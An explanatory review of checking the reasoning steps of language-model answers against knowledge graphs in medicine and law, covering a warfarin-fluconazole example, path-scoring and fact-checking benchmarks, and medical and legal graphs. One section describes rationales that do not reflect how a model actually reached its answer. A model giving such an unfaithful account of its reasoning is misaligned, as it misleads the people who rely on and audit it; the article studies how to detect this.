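# Checking the reasoning steps of language-model answers against knowledge graphs in high-stakes domains

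## What is being checked, and against what

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. This written reasoning is called a *rationale* or, by many researchers, a chain of thought. A *knowledge graph* is a machine-readable store of facts, in which nodes represent entities such as drugs, enzymes or statutes, and named links represent the relations between them. A program can look up the separate steps of a rationale in the graph, whereas ordinary tests mark only the final answer. This kind of checking is most appealing in fields like medicine and law, where someone has to act on the answer and may have to defend it afterwards.

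Take a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, who starts a course of fluconazole, an antifungal. A doctor asks a model for the main danger. The model answers "bleeding" and gives this rationale:

1. Fluconazole inhibits the enzyme CYP2C9.
2. CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin.
3. So the level of warfarin in the blood rises.
4. So bleeding becomes more likely.

The pharmacology is sound, with some qualifications. The June 2026 version of the warfarin label hosted by the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists fluconazole as an inhibitor of the enzyme CYP2C9. Such inhibitors can increase a patient's exposure to warfarin and raise the INR, a laboratory measure of how slowly blood clots. The FDA's label for *DIFLUCAN*, a brand of fluconazole, classes the drug as a "moderate" CYP2C9 inhibitor and reports bleeding in patients who took it with warfarin. The review *Pharmacological Management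 of Oral and Esophageal Candidiasis* briefly describes most of this chain.

Steps 2 and 3 need qualification. Warfarin is a mixture of two mirror-image forms; the more potent one is broken down by CYP2C9 and the weaker by other enzymes. According to the FDA label for warfarin, studies of antibiotics and antifungals as a group "have not shown consistent effects" on warfarin levels. Responses also vary from person to person. In a trial of 13 healthy men described in the FDA label for fluconazole, the drug increased warfarin's effect on clotting time by an average of 7%, excluding one man whose response doubled.

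### Facts, paths and inferences

A *step* is one assertion or inference in a rationale, small enough to judge on its own. Sentences are unreliable units because one sentence can contain several steps, as in "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin", which contains two.

Steps 1 and 2 are the sort of thing a knowledge graph stores. Each stored fact is a *triple*, made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity:

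- (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9)
- (CYP2C9, metabolizes, warfarin)

A *path* is a chain of triples in which each begins where the last one ended. Each triple is one *hop*, so these two triples make a two-hop path from fluconazole to warfarin. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. The graph G is a set of triples (h, r, t), where h and t belong to the set of entities E and r belongs to the set of relations R. A path of length n is e₀ –r₁→ e₁ –r₂→ … –rₙ→ eₙ. The paper defines a valid reasoning path as one that starts at an entity in the question and ends at the answer.

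Steps 3 and 4 are different because the path contains nothing about rising drug levels. To get from the two stored facts to step 3, a reader has to add the rule that if one drug inhibits an enzyme that breaks down another, the first tends to raise the level of the second. Step 4 needs a further rule, that more warfarin in the blood means more bleeding. A graph may well contain the triple (warfarin, has side effect, bleeding), but that triple has no information about dose.

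The graph determines which steps count as stored facts. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026), a survey of medical graphs, gives "drug interacts with drug" as a typical triple. Such a graph could link fluconazole to warfarin in a single hop, which would confirm that the two drugs interact but not how. Rifampin, an antibiotic, also interacts with warfarin, but in the opposite way to fluconazole, by speeding up CYP2C9 and weakening warfarin's effect. A program that accepted any link between two drugs as support would pass a rationale that had the effect backwards.

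### Why the answer alone is not enough

Suppose the model had written CYP2D6, another liver enzyme, wherever the rationale has CYP2C9. Steps 1 and 2 would then be false. CYP2D6 is not among the six enzymes listed on the FDA label for warfarin, or the three listed as targets on the FDA label for fluconazole. The answer would still be "bleeding", so anyone marking only the answer would give full credit.

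The explanation can still do harm. A pharmacist who believes it may search the patient's other prescriptions for drugs that CYP2D6 breaks down. That search could miss fluvastatin, a cholesterol drug that CYP2C9 breaks down and that carries a higher risk of muscle damage when the patient also takes fluconazole.

A false step that leads to a correct answer for one patient can also lead to a wrong answer for the next. If the model was actually relying on a broader rule, such as "drugs against infection inhibit CYP2C9", it would be right about fluconazole but badly wrong about rifampin, where the worry is that warfarin will work too weakly and the patient will form a clot. One correct answer about fluconazole can't show which rule the model used. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that very different processes, including recall of a question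 from the training data, can produce the same answer, so accuracy gives a developer little to debug with. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model made the right diagnosis 95% of the time, but experts found clinically wrong steps in about 68% of its rationales.

Legal answers go wrong in a similar way. *LegalScope* (2026), which tests whether models that do well on law exams also do well on real cases, found fluent answers that cited plausible rules but reached their conclusions by stating a rule too broadly, omitting a condition, or adding facts. In one typical case, answers defended the refusal of a new expert appraisal with details about the appraisal that are not in the case record. They lost marks for those details but kept most of their credit for citation and argument.

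Good prose makes such faults harder to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. None wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, yet at first glance the judgments looked legally valid even to the exam's own jury. The models are now a generation or more old, but *LegalScope*, which is recent, reports much the same problem.

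In law, there is a further reason to check the reasoning, because it is part of what a court produces. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, ranks appropriate reasoning above correct prediction of the ruling, because a wrong prediction may come from real ambiguity in the case, while a court's legitimacy comes from sound reasoning. If that is right, grading only the outcome can reward bad reasoning that reaches the correct ruling and penalize good reasoning about a close case.

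A second model could grade the reasoning. *LegalScope* tried this and compared the model's grades with those of two practicing Chinese lawyers. The scores correlated closely on exam questions (r = .910) but much less on individual answers to real cases (r = .312). Some of that drop is probably due to the task, because the lawyers agreed only moderately with each other on whether an argument was sound (a weighted kappa of .559, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A lookup in a graph at least returns the same result every time, and a reader can inspect the triple behind it. Nwadike and colleagues also prefer explicit mechanical checks where possible, and treat grading against a rubric as weaker evidence.

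### Three separate questions

A *checker* is the whole procedure that takes a rationale and a graph and returns a verdict on each step. Before relying on one, it helps to know which of these questions it answers:

- Is each step true?
- Does the conclusion follow from the steps?
- Is this how the model reached its answer?

**Is each step true?** A graph is most useful for this question, though it can only show whether a step agrees with a source. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call a step's agreement with the question and any evidence supplied with it "groundedness". A checker uses the graph as the evidence instead, so its verdict can be wrong if the graph has an error or lacks the fact.

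**Does the conclusion follow?** Lee and Hockenmaier use "validity" to mean that a step follows from the earlier steps. They distinguish it from groundedness with the example of a step that says Einstein died in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the supplied material gives the correct year, 1955. It is invalid if the earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, because those premises imply 1955.

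Reasoning steps can also all be true without establishing the conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of finding Justin Bieber's brother through the path Justin Bieber –child of→ Jeremy Bieber –father of→ Jaxon Bieber. Both triples are true, but the same two relations could lead to a sister, so the conclusion also requires the fact that Jaxon is male.

How strictly a conclusion must follow from its premises varies by field. In logic, the premises must guarantee it. In medicine they rarely do, and *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires only that each inference be "clinically defensible" on the evidence available at that point. Step 3 of the warfarin rationale meets this standard, though its premises don't guarantee its conclusion. Fluconazole inhibits the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, but some patients' clotting will hardly change. In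 law, the usual problem is a condition that the rationale hasn't established. If a statute applies only when four conditions are met, a rationale that establishes three of them has not shown that the statute applies, even if every sentence is accurate.

**Is this how the model reached its answer?** The rationale is text the model produced, and it may not describe the computation behind the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, one could edit step 1 to read "fluconazole speeds up CYP2C9" and have the model continue. If it still concludes "bleeding", the written steps probably had little effect on the answer. They accept that rationales often don't fully reflect the computation, but argue that researchers should measure and improve how well they do rather than give up on checking steps.

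The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. A model might have memorized from a textbook that warfarin plus fluconazole can cause bleeding, and then composed four correct steps to go with it. The steps are true and the conclusion follows from them, but they don't describe how the model reached its answer. Another model might really have relied on CYP2D6 and written exactly that, so its rationale accurately describes mistaken reasoning. Checking against a graph can catch the CYP2D6 mistake, but it can't detect that the first model reached its answer another way, because every triple in its steps matches the graph.

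Researchers use the word "faithful" in two senses, which causes confusion. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means that a text is consistent with its source material and with its own earlier steps. Nguyen and colleagues use it in roughly this way. They turn a rationale's steps into triples and call the rationale faithful if the graph contains the resulting path from the question to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues instead call a rationale faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. From here on, *faithful* has only this second meaning. A step or rationale that the graph confirms under a stated rule is *graph-supported*, whatever term the original paper uses. The memorizing model's rationale is therefore graph-supported but unfaithful, and the CYP2D6 rationale is faithful but not graph-supported.

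### The graphs and how a program queries them

General-purpose graphs, such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia, cover people, places, works, organizations and some science. Freebase, the older graph that Nguyen and colleagues used, holds about 126 million triples. Medical graphs are narrower and denser. Many build on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government resource that links the terms of many medical vocabularies. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe PrimeKG, which merges 20 sources into more than 129,000 nodes and 4 million links, and SPOKE, which draws on 41 databases. These graphs mostly record that a relation exists. In *Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that graphs like the UMLS graph often omit diagnostic thresholds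 and conditions that depend on context. They instead built "reasoning graphs" from clinical guidelines and legal provisions, covering 25 categories of disease and eight types of criminal offense.

A program questions a graph by sending it a pattern with blanks. The standard language for many graphs, Wikidata and DBpedia among them, is SPARQL. With readable names in place of the codes that real graphs use, a query about the warfarin case looks like this:

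```
ASK {
  fluconazole  inhibits     ?enzyme .
  ?enzyme      metabolizes  warfarin .
}
```

The question mark makes "enzyme" a blank, and the database returns "true" if anything in the graph can fill it in both lines. Replacing ASK with SELECT returns the names that fit, here CYP2C9. The query above still returns "true" for the false CYP2D6 rationale, because CYP2C9 fills the blank whatever the model wrote. A "true" result therefore means only that some path joins the two drugs. To test the model's own steps, the program has to put the model's enzyme into the pattern. It then has to decide how to interpret a "false" result, which may mean that the step is wrong or only that nobody has entered the fact.

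## Earlier work on checking single claims against knowledge graphs

Researchers were checking claims against knowledge graphs years before language models wrote rationales. Their programs scored short statements, such as "Rome is the capital of Italy", one at a time. Step checking builds on these methods and has the same main weakness, which is that many of them treat a missing fact as a false one.

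### Scoring a claim by its paths

A direct lookup works only if someone has entered the exact fact. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, looked for indirect support instead. They expected a short path to join the two entities of a true statement, and no short path to join those of a false one. They also gave less weight to paths through very general entities, because almost anything connects to "United States". Their graph held 3 million entities and about 23 million links, taken from the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages. They scored each path like this:

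score = 1 / (1 + log k(v₂) + … + log k(vₙ₋₁))

Here v₁ to vₙ are the nodes on the path, and k(v) is the number of statements in which node v appears. The sum leaves out the two end nodes, so a direct link scores 1. A claim gets the score of its highest-scoring path.

Suppose a graph has no direct link between fluconazole and warfarin, but both link to CYP2C9, which appears in 20 statements. The path through CYP2C9 scores 1 / (1 + ln 20), or 0.25. Both drugs also link to the node "medication", which appears in 10,000 statements, so that path scores only 0.10. The claim that fluconazole affects warfarin gets the higher score, 0.25. A longer path can score higher than a shorter one: a path through two nodes with four statements each would score 0.27.

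Ciampaglia and colleagues tested the method on film directors, presidents' spouses and the capitals of US states and of countries. They removed the direct link for each true statement, so the method had to rely on other paths. True statements outscored false ones 95% of the time for directors, 98% for spouses, 100% for state capitals and 95% for national capitals. (Ciampaglia and colleagues' *Correction* (2015) changed the state capitals figure from the original paper's 61% to 100%.) The method did much worse on statements about people's degrees and employers, taken from Wikipedia's text. Its scores had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.09 with human ratings, partly because the graph held few facts about those people.

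Even the good results are only for ranking claims. A score of 0.25 doesn't mean a claim has a 25% chance of being true, and a ranking doesn't provide the cut-off a checker needs to pass or fail a single step.

The formula also ignores the relation a claim states, because Ciampaglia and colleagues discarded the names and directions of the links. They acknowledge that the method suits only the simplest relations, such as "is a", and can't handle negation. In the warfarin example, "fluconazole speeds up CYP2C9" would get a perfect score because a link joins the two, even though that link records the opposite effect.

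Later systems took the claimed relation into account again. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017), by four of the same researchers, models the graph as a network of pipes and measures how much "knowledge" can flow from one entity to the other along several paths at once. *Unsupervised Discovery of Corroborative Paths for Fact Validation* (2019), by Syed, Röder and Ngonga Ngomo, introduced COPAAL, which uses the graph itself to find which sequences of relations tend to accompany the claimed one. In their example, DBpedia lacked Barack Obama's nationality but contained the path Barack Obama –birthPlace→ Hawaii –country→ United States. Being born in a country doesn't prove citizenship, but the two tend to occur together.

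COPAAL measures how closely they go together with an approximation of normalized pointwise mutual information:

strength = log [ P(path and relation) / (P(path) × P(relation)) ] / −log P(path and relation)

P(path) is the share of entity pairs of the right types that the path joins, P(relation) is the share that the claimed relation joins, and P(path and relation) is the share that both join. For example, if the birthplace path joins 10 of 1,000 person-country pairs, the nationality relation joins 10, and both join 8, the strength is 0.91. If both joined only one pair, it would be 0.33.

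COPAAL then combines the strengths of all the paths it finds by subtracting each from 1, multiplying the results, and subtracting that product from 1. For the claim that someone was born in a certain town, Syed and colleagues report a strength of 0.65 for a link giving the town as the person's hometown and 0.63 for a parent's birth there. Combined, they give 1 − (0.35 × 0.37), or 0.87. Adding a child born in the town, at 0.60, raises the score to 0.95. The calculation treats the paths as independent evidence, which they aren't, since families often stay in one place. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that having many paths occasionally makes the scores too high.

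On six test sets built from DBpedia, COPAAL achieved an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.73 and 0.94. AUC is the probability that a true fact scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. COPAAL scored lowest on the set whose false facts have the wrong relation between the two entities, the same kind of error as in "fluconazole speeds up CYP2C9".

A person can inspect a path, just as with a direct lookup, but path methods fail when the graph has no path between the two entities. *HybridFC* (2024) reports that COPAAL scored an award fact from a standard test set 0.0 for this reason. Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues ran COPAAL on Wikidata in *No Need to Be a Know-It-All* (2026) and got an AUC of 0.79 on one test set but only 0.53 and 0.51 on two others. Adding facts extracted from Wikipedia text raised the 0.51 to 0.75, mostly by raising the scores of true claims. Evidence against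 false claims remained hard to find because graphs and encyclopedias mainly record what is true.

### FactKG: claims in ordinary English

Path methods take a triple as input, but people and language models write claims as sentences. *FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents about 108,000 English claims for programs to check against DBpedia. Each claim is labelled Supported or Refuted and belongs to one of five types.

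| Type | Example | What the program must find | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | "AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft." | One triple | 19,530 |
| Conjunction | "AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft." | Every triple in the claim | 37,097 |
| Existence | "Meyer Werft had a parent company." | Any triple with this entity and relation | 9,172 |
| Multi-hop | "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg." | A path through an entity that the claim doesn't name | 27,262 |
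| Negation | "AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg." | Depends on what "not" applies to | 15,613 |

The Supported claims come mainly from WebNLG, a collection of sentences that people wrote to express given DBpedia triples, so each sentence was already paired with its evidence. Kim and colleagues made multi-hop claims by replacing a named entity with its type, such as "Meyer Werft" with "a company". Existence claims came from templates, and a language model added most of the negations.

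For most Refuted claims, they swapped in another entity of the same type that was more than four hops from everything in the original claim. A language model also had to judge that the old and new sentences contradicted each other. For some one-hop claims, they swapped the relation instead, for example changing a player's current team to a former team. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 altered claims, and both agreed that 99.4% were false.

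Negation made labeling harder. "AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft, not in New York" counts as Supported, but "AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in New York" counts as Refuted. In the second sentence, "not" is taken to apply to the builder, and Meyer Werft did build the ship. Many readers would still call that sentence true, since the ship was built in Papenburg.

Kim and colleagues also rewrote many claims in a conversational style or as questions. For example, they treated "When was Messi in Barcelona?" as a claim that he was there.

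### What two labels leave out

*FEVER*, an earlier and widely used set of claims that programs check against Wikipedia text, has the labels Supported, Refuted and "not enough information". FactKG has only the first two, so a program must choose one even when the graph doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

A graph of positive facts rarely refutes a claim by itself. The triple (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, Meyer Werft) contradicts "AIDAstella was built by Samsung" only if a ship has a single builder. That assumption is reasonable for ships, but a drug can inhibit several enzymes, so the triple (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) doesn't refute "fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6". The proper verdict is "unknown" unless the graph records that fluconazole does not inhibit CYP2D6, or someone has certified that the graph lists every enzyme the drug inhibits. The rule that a missing fact is unknown, not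 false, is called the *open-world assumption*.

FactKG largely treats a missing fact as false. The claim "she had a spouse" is false if DBpedia lists no spouse, although the person may have married without anyone recording it. This is workable for a benchmark, where the task is to agree with DBpedia. But a program trained on FactKG can learn to label a claim Refuted whenever the graph has no matching triple. If a hospital then used that program to check a rationale, the program would reject correct statements about a new drug because the graph was out of date.

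Kim and colleagues built the original baseline by adapting GEAR, a system for weighing several pieces of text evidence. One classifier predicts which relations matter to the claim, and another predicts how many hops to follow. The program then searches for paths that reach another entity in the claim. If it finds none, it passes a random path as evidence to the final classifier, which has no way to report that the search failed.

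### Which methods do best on FactKG

The adapted GEAR reached 77.65% accuracy. To see how much the graph contributed, Kim and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model often used as a classifier, on the claims alone. BERT reached 65.20%, compared with 51.35% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that improvement may come from facts BERT had seen in Wikipedia, and some from patterns in how the claims were made. On multi-hop claims, BERT did slightly better than GEAR, 70.06% to 68.84%, probably because GEAR often retrieved the wrong path.

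*FactGenius* (Gautam and Pop, 2024) uses a larger language model to find the evidence. The program lists the relations attached to each entity in the claim, and Llama 3 picks those that seem useful. Because the model may misspell a relation or make one up, the program checks each choice against the real list by *fuzzy matching*, which accepts strings that differ by only a few characters. It can also match a relation that the model assigned to the wrong entity. For a claim about the mass of the asteroid 1097 Vicia, for instance, the model might list one of the asteroid's relations under the number "4.1". A second classifier then uses the selected triples to give a verdict on the claim. Gautam and Pop report that this clearly beat earlier systems, especially when they trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the classifier. RoBERTa without any evidence reached 68%.

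A simpler method has since done better. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, took every triple one hop from the claim's entities, wrote them out as text after the claim, and trained BERT on the result. It reached 92.68%, close to the 93.49% that Opsahl had reported for the same approach in 2024. They compared it with programs that use the shape of the graph more directly:

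| Method | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Kim and colleagues) | None | 65.20% |
| Decision trees on 29 hand-made features (Upadhyay and colleagues) | Statistics about the nearby graph | 66.54% |
| RoBERTa (Gautam and Pop) | None | 68% |
| Graph neural network (Upadhyay and colleagues) | Nearby triples, as a graph | 69.64% |
| Adapted GEAR (Kim and colleagues) | Retrieved paths | 77.65% |
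| BERT (Upadhyay and colleagues) | Nearby triples, as text | 92.68% |

The graph neural network's poor result is surprising because this type of model passes information between neighboring nodes. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that it handles absent links badly and loses the word-by-word comparison between claim and evidence. That explanation fits the results on negation claims, where the graph neural network got 50.61% right and BERT got 91.70%. BERT did worst on multi-hop claims, getting 80.08% right.

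The best score came from training on 86,367 labeled claims, which few hospitals or law firms could supply. With 9,645 training claims, BERT was only 52.70% accurate, barely better than guessing. This was partly because BERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about half of the inputs were longer, so the program cut them off. When GPT-4.1-mini first chose the ten most relevant triples, accuracy rose to 78.85%. Choosing ten by word overlap gave 77.54%, so most of the benefit came from shortening the list.

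General-purpose language models need no such training. Upadhyay and colleagues gave 300 claims to two of them, with and without the nearby triples. The triples raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 71.67% to 84.33% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.67% to 84.00%. OpenAI has long since surpassed both of these small models, so current models may well score higher. The models also cited the triples they relied on, which readers can check.

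Even a system that scores 93% on FactKG may not do as well on rationales. Most false claims in FactKG contain an entity more than four hops away, so the evidence for them is often in separate pieces. Upadhyay and colleagues found that this fragmentation was associated with the Refuted label. Fragmentation makes the task easier, but it can't explain the whole score, since decision trees with that information reached only 66.54%. In a medical rationale, the wrong entity is often a close neighbor of the right one. CYP2D6 and CYP2C9, for instance, are linked to many of the same drugs.

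FactKG also supplies the DBpedia entities for each claim, so a program does not have to work out which node a phrase refers to. A checker that works on text written by a language model has to identify the nodes itself.

### Using language models to check the graph

The work so far treats the graph as the authority. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, reversed the roles and tested whether language models can tell which facts in a graph are correct. If they could, a checker might fall back on a model when the graph lacked a fact or looked wrong. Their benchmark, FactCheck, has 13,530 facts in three sets:

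- **FactBench** has 2,800 facts with 10 relations, drawn from DBpedia and Freebase. About 54% are true, and researchers made the rest by altering true ones.
- **YAGO** has 1,386 facts with 16 relations, from a general-purpose graph of the same name. About 99% are true.
- **DBpedia** has 9,344 facts with 1,092 relations. About 85% are true.

In the last two sets, the errors are facts in the graph that human annotators judged to be false. The DBpedia facts come from the October 2015 release, which FactKG also uses, so some of FactKG's "Supported" claims are probably false in the real world.

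Shami and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than today's best. In the simplest setting, a model answered from memory, given either a bare question or stricter instructions, which in one version included a few worked examples. In another, a program turned the fact into a sentence and search questions, collected web pages through Google, removed pages from the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia, and gave the model the most relevant passages. In a further setting, the four open models voted and another model broke ties.

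The benchmark reports an F1 score for true facts and another for false ones. The F1 score for false facts is high only if the model catches most of them and is usually right when it calls a fact false. These are the results for Gemma 2 and for the vote, with the score for true facts first:

| Facts from | Memory, bare question | Memory, with examples | Web passages | Vote, with web passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
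| FactBench | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| YAGO | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.93 / 0.02 |
| DBpedia | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.80 / 0.39 |

Web passages helped a great deal on FactBench, which has ten familiar relations such as birthplace and spouse. On DBpedia, they made Gemma 2 slightly better at spotting false facts but worse at accepting true ones. Shami and colleagues suspect that DBpedia's many different relations make it harder to search for the right evidence. Mistral had the best score for true DBpedia facts, 0.89, when given examples but no web passages, but it scored only 0.20 for false ones in that setting. The better setting therefore depends on whether a user cares more about catching false facts or accepting true ones.

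Voting made the results more consistent but didn't reliably beat the best single model. On YAGO, Mistral with web passages scored 0.96 on true facts, higher than any vote. The models tended to make the same mistakes, particularly when they read the same passages, and voting can't correct an error that most of the models share.

Using web passages also took longer. Answering a bare question from memory took between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, while answering with web passages took between 1.6 and 2.9 seconds, plus about six minutes per fact to collect the pages beforehand.

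Shami and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores for false YAGO facts to a bias toward answering "true", but their own error counts point to *false alarms*, meaning true statements that the model marked as wrong. Only about 14 of the 1,386 facts are false, yet they list 207 mistakes by Gemma 2. Even if it missed every false fact, more than 190 of those mistakes must have been false alarms. When nearly all statements are true, false alarms outnumber real errors even at a modest false-alarm rate. A doctor who had to review 190 false alarms to find a handful of mistakes would soon stop checking. Rationales from a good model may pose the same problem, since most of their statements are also likely to be true.

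### From single claims to rationales

All of these methods give one verdict on one claim. They could check the first two steps of the original warfarin rationale, but the steps of a rationale also depend on one another. Suppose a model writes:

1. Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C19.
2. CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin.
3. So the level of warfarin in the blood rises.

Steps 1 and 2 are both true, so a program that checks them separately would pass them. But they don't support step 3, because they concern different enzymes. FactKG's multi-hop claims come closest to testing for this, since the same unnamed entity has to appear in both triples, but the program returns one label for the whole claim and doesn't identify which connection failed. Each claim is also a single sentence that makes sense alone, whereas a step in a rationale may read "this slows its breakdown", which a program can't look up without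 the sentences before it.

Step 3 raises a different difficulty because it is an inference that no triple states. A path through CYP2C9 joins the two drugs, but the formula of Ciampaglia and colleagues would give step 3 the same score as "the level of warfarin falls". COPAAL could distinguish the two only if the graph already had relations such as "raises the level of" and "lowers the level of", with enough examples of each to show which paths go with which relation. Otherwise the rule behind step 3 has to come from outside the graph, and whoever builds the checker has to decide which such rules to accept.

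## Choosing a graph and linking questions and answers to it

A checker can confirm only the kinds of fact that its graph stores, so its builder has to choose a graph that suits the questions. The builder then has to match the words of each question and answer to nodes in the graph. Many checkers also need a *reference path*, which connects the question's entities to the correct answer and is the standard for judging a rationale.

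### Four medical graphs

UMLS has the broadest coverage. It groups different names for the same thing, so "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" share one identifier. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) counted about 3.49 million concepts in the 2025AB release, drawn from 190 vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, the US national standard for electronic health records. PrimeKG and the integrative Biomedical Knowledge Hub (iBKH) are research graphs that merge existing databases.

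| Graph | Approximate size | What its links record | Sources and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 3.5 million concepts | Categories, causes, treatments and much else | 190 vocabularies; two releases a year |
| SNOMED CT | More than 350,000 concepts | Mostly definitions, such as a disease's category, cause and place in the body | One vocabulary; regular releases |
| PrimeKG | 129,000 nodes, 4 million links | Links among diseases, drugs, genes, symptoms and anatomy | 20 sources; a research group's merger |
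| iBKH | 2.4 million nodes, 48 million links | Much the same, plus dietary supplements | 18 databases; a research group's merger |

The types of relation in a graph matter more to a checker than the graph's size. A checker can use SNOMED CT to confirm that pneumococcal pneumonia affects the lungs and is caused by a bacterium, but not which antibiotic treats it, because SNOMED CT's disease definitions don't include treatment. UMLS draws on other vocabularies for such facts. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) gives the example (aspirin, may treat, myocardial infarction) and a longer path in which diabetes predisposes a patient to kidney disease, which causes anemia.

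PrimeKG suits questions that lead from symptoms to a disease or from a disease to a drug, and it separates a drug's approved uses from its contraindications. It is less useful for checking the warfarin rationale, because it labels a drug's link to an enzyme "enzyme" whether the drug blocks the enzyme or the enzyme breaks down the drug. A checker could confirm that fluconazole and warfarin are both linked to CYP2C9, but not that fluconazole inhibits it. iBKH would be the natural choice for questions about herbal supplements.

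Few projects use all of UMLS. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, which searches UMLS for likely diagnoses. A physician reviewed the 270 types of relation in UMLS and kept the 107 most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of". This makes searching faster, but the reduced graph can't be used to confirm a reasoning step that depends on a discarded relation, even if the step is true.

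Graphs also differ in how they are maintained. NLM supplies history files with its 2026 release that go back to 2004 and list dropped concepts and codes, so a builder can tell whether a missing node once existed. A merged research graph doesn't change until someone rebuilds it.

The same two entities can also be close together in one graph and far apart in another. *LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance from patients' findings to their correct diagnoses. Most diagnoses were one or two hops away in UMLS, but many were further away in PrimeKG, up to four or five hops. A search that stops after two hops would miss many correct diagnoses in PrimeKG.

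Cheng and colleagues show how a tight hop limit can exclude a relevant diagnosis. A model proposed five diagnoses for a patient who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A filter removed any diagnosis more than one hop from the patient's findings, which kept asthma but excluded low blood volume, a condition that often accompanies ketoacidosis.

A loose limit on path length is also a problem, because finding a path becomes weak evidence. The most connected concepts in their version of UMLS have about 33,000 direct neighbors on average, and a two-hop search from one of them can cover more than a billion links, counting repeats. At that range, a path connects almost any two concepts.

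### Legal graphs

Law has no equivalent of UMLS, and Dedhia and colleagues list law among the fields that lack a standard graph. The machine-readable legal data that does exist mostly describes documents. The European Union, for example, publishes data on its legislation and case law that anyone can query in SPARQL. A program can use this data to check whether a directive exists, whether it was in force on a given date, or whether a later act amended it. These checks would catch an invented citation, but they wouldn't show whether the facts of a case satisfy the cited article, because the article's content is still ordinary prose. LegalRuleML, a standard format, can represent the rules themselves, including exceptions, but someone has to encode each statute.

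Legal rules are hard to encode as triples because they come with conditions, whereas a pharmacological fact such as (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) needs none. Under a typical assault rule, a person who intentionally injures another is guilty unless they acted in self-defense, and that defense fails if they used excessive force. The triple (intentional injury, constitutes, assault) would give the wrong result in every valid case of self-defense.

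Adding triples alone doesn't solve this. If a graph links four conditions to an offense, the links don't show whether the offense requires all four or any one of them. A builder can give the rule its own node and label the links "requires", "is satisfied by either" or "is defeated by". But a program then needs instructions for combining those labels as well as for following a path.

Exceptions also conflict with the open-world assumption. To apply the assault rule, a program must establish that self-defense doesn't apply. If the case record never mentions self-defense, the assumption leaves it unknown whether self-defense applies, so the program can't reach a verdict. Courts avoid this problem with rules about who has to raise and prove each point. A legal checker would also need these rules, which vary between countries and between defenses.

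### Matching phrases to nodes

*Entity linking* means matching a phrase in a text to the node that stands for the same thing. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, used it to build a collection of medical questions with written rationales. Their graph was PrimeKG and their language model was GPT-4o. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the medical entities in the question and the answer, and gives each a type, such as drug, disease or anatomy.
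2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the nodes whose names are most similar to each entity.
3. If one of these candidates has exactly the same name, ignoring capital letters, the program selects it.
4. If none does, the program takes the most similar candidate, provided that its similarity is above 0.85.
5. If no candidate is that similar, GPT-4o reads the question and answer and chooses one from the list, or replies that none is suitable.

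The similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors:

cos(e, s) = (e · s) / (‖e‖ × ‖s‖)

Here e stands for the entity and s for the candidate node. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the patient has difficulty walking, a broad-based gait and "bilateral optic disc swelling", and the diagnosis is medulloblastoma, a brain tumor. PrimeKG has nodes for the first two findings. The program links the third to "Abnormality of the optic disc" (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye).

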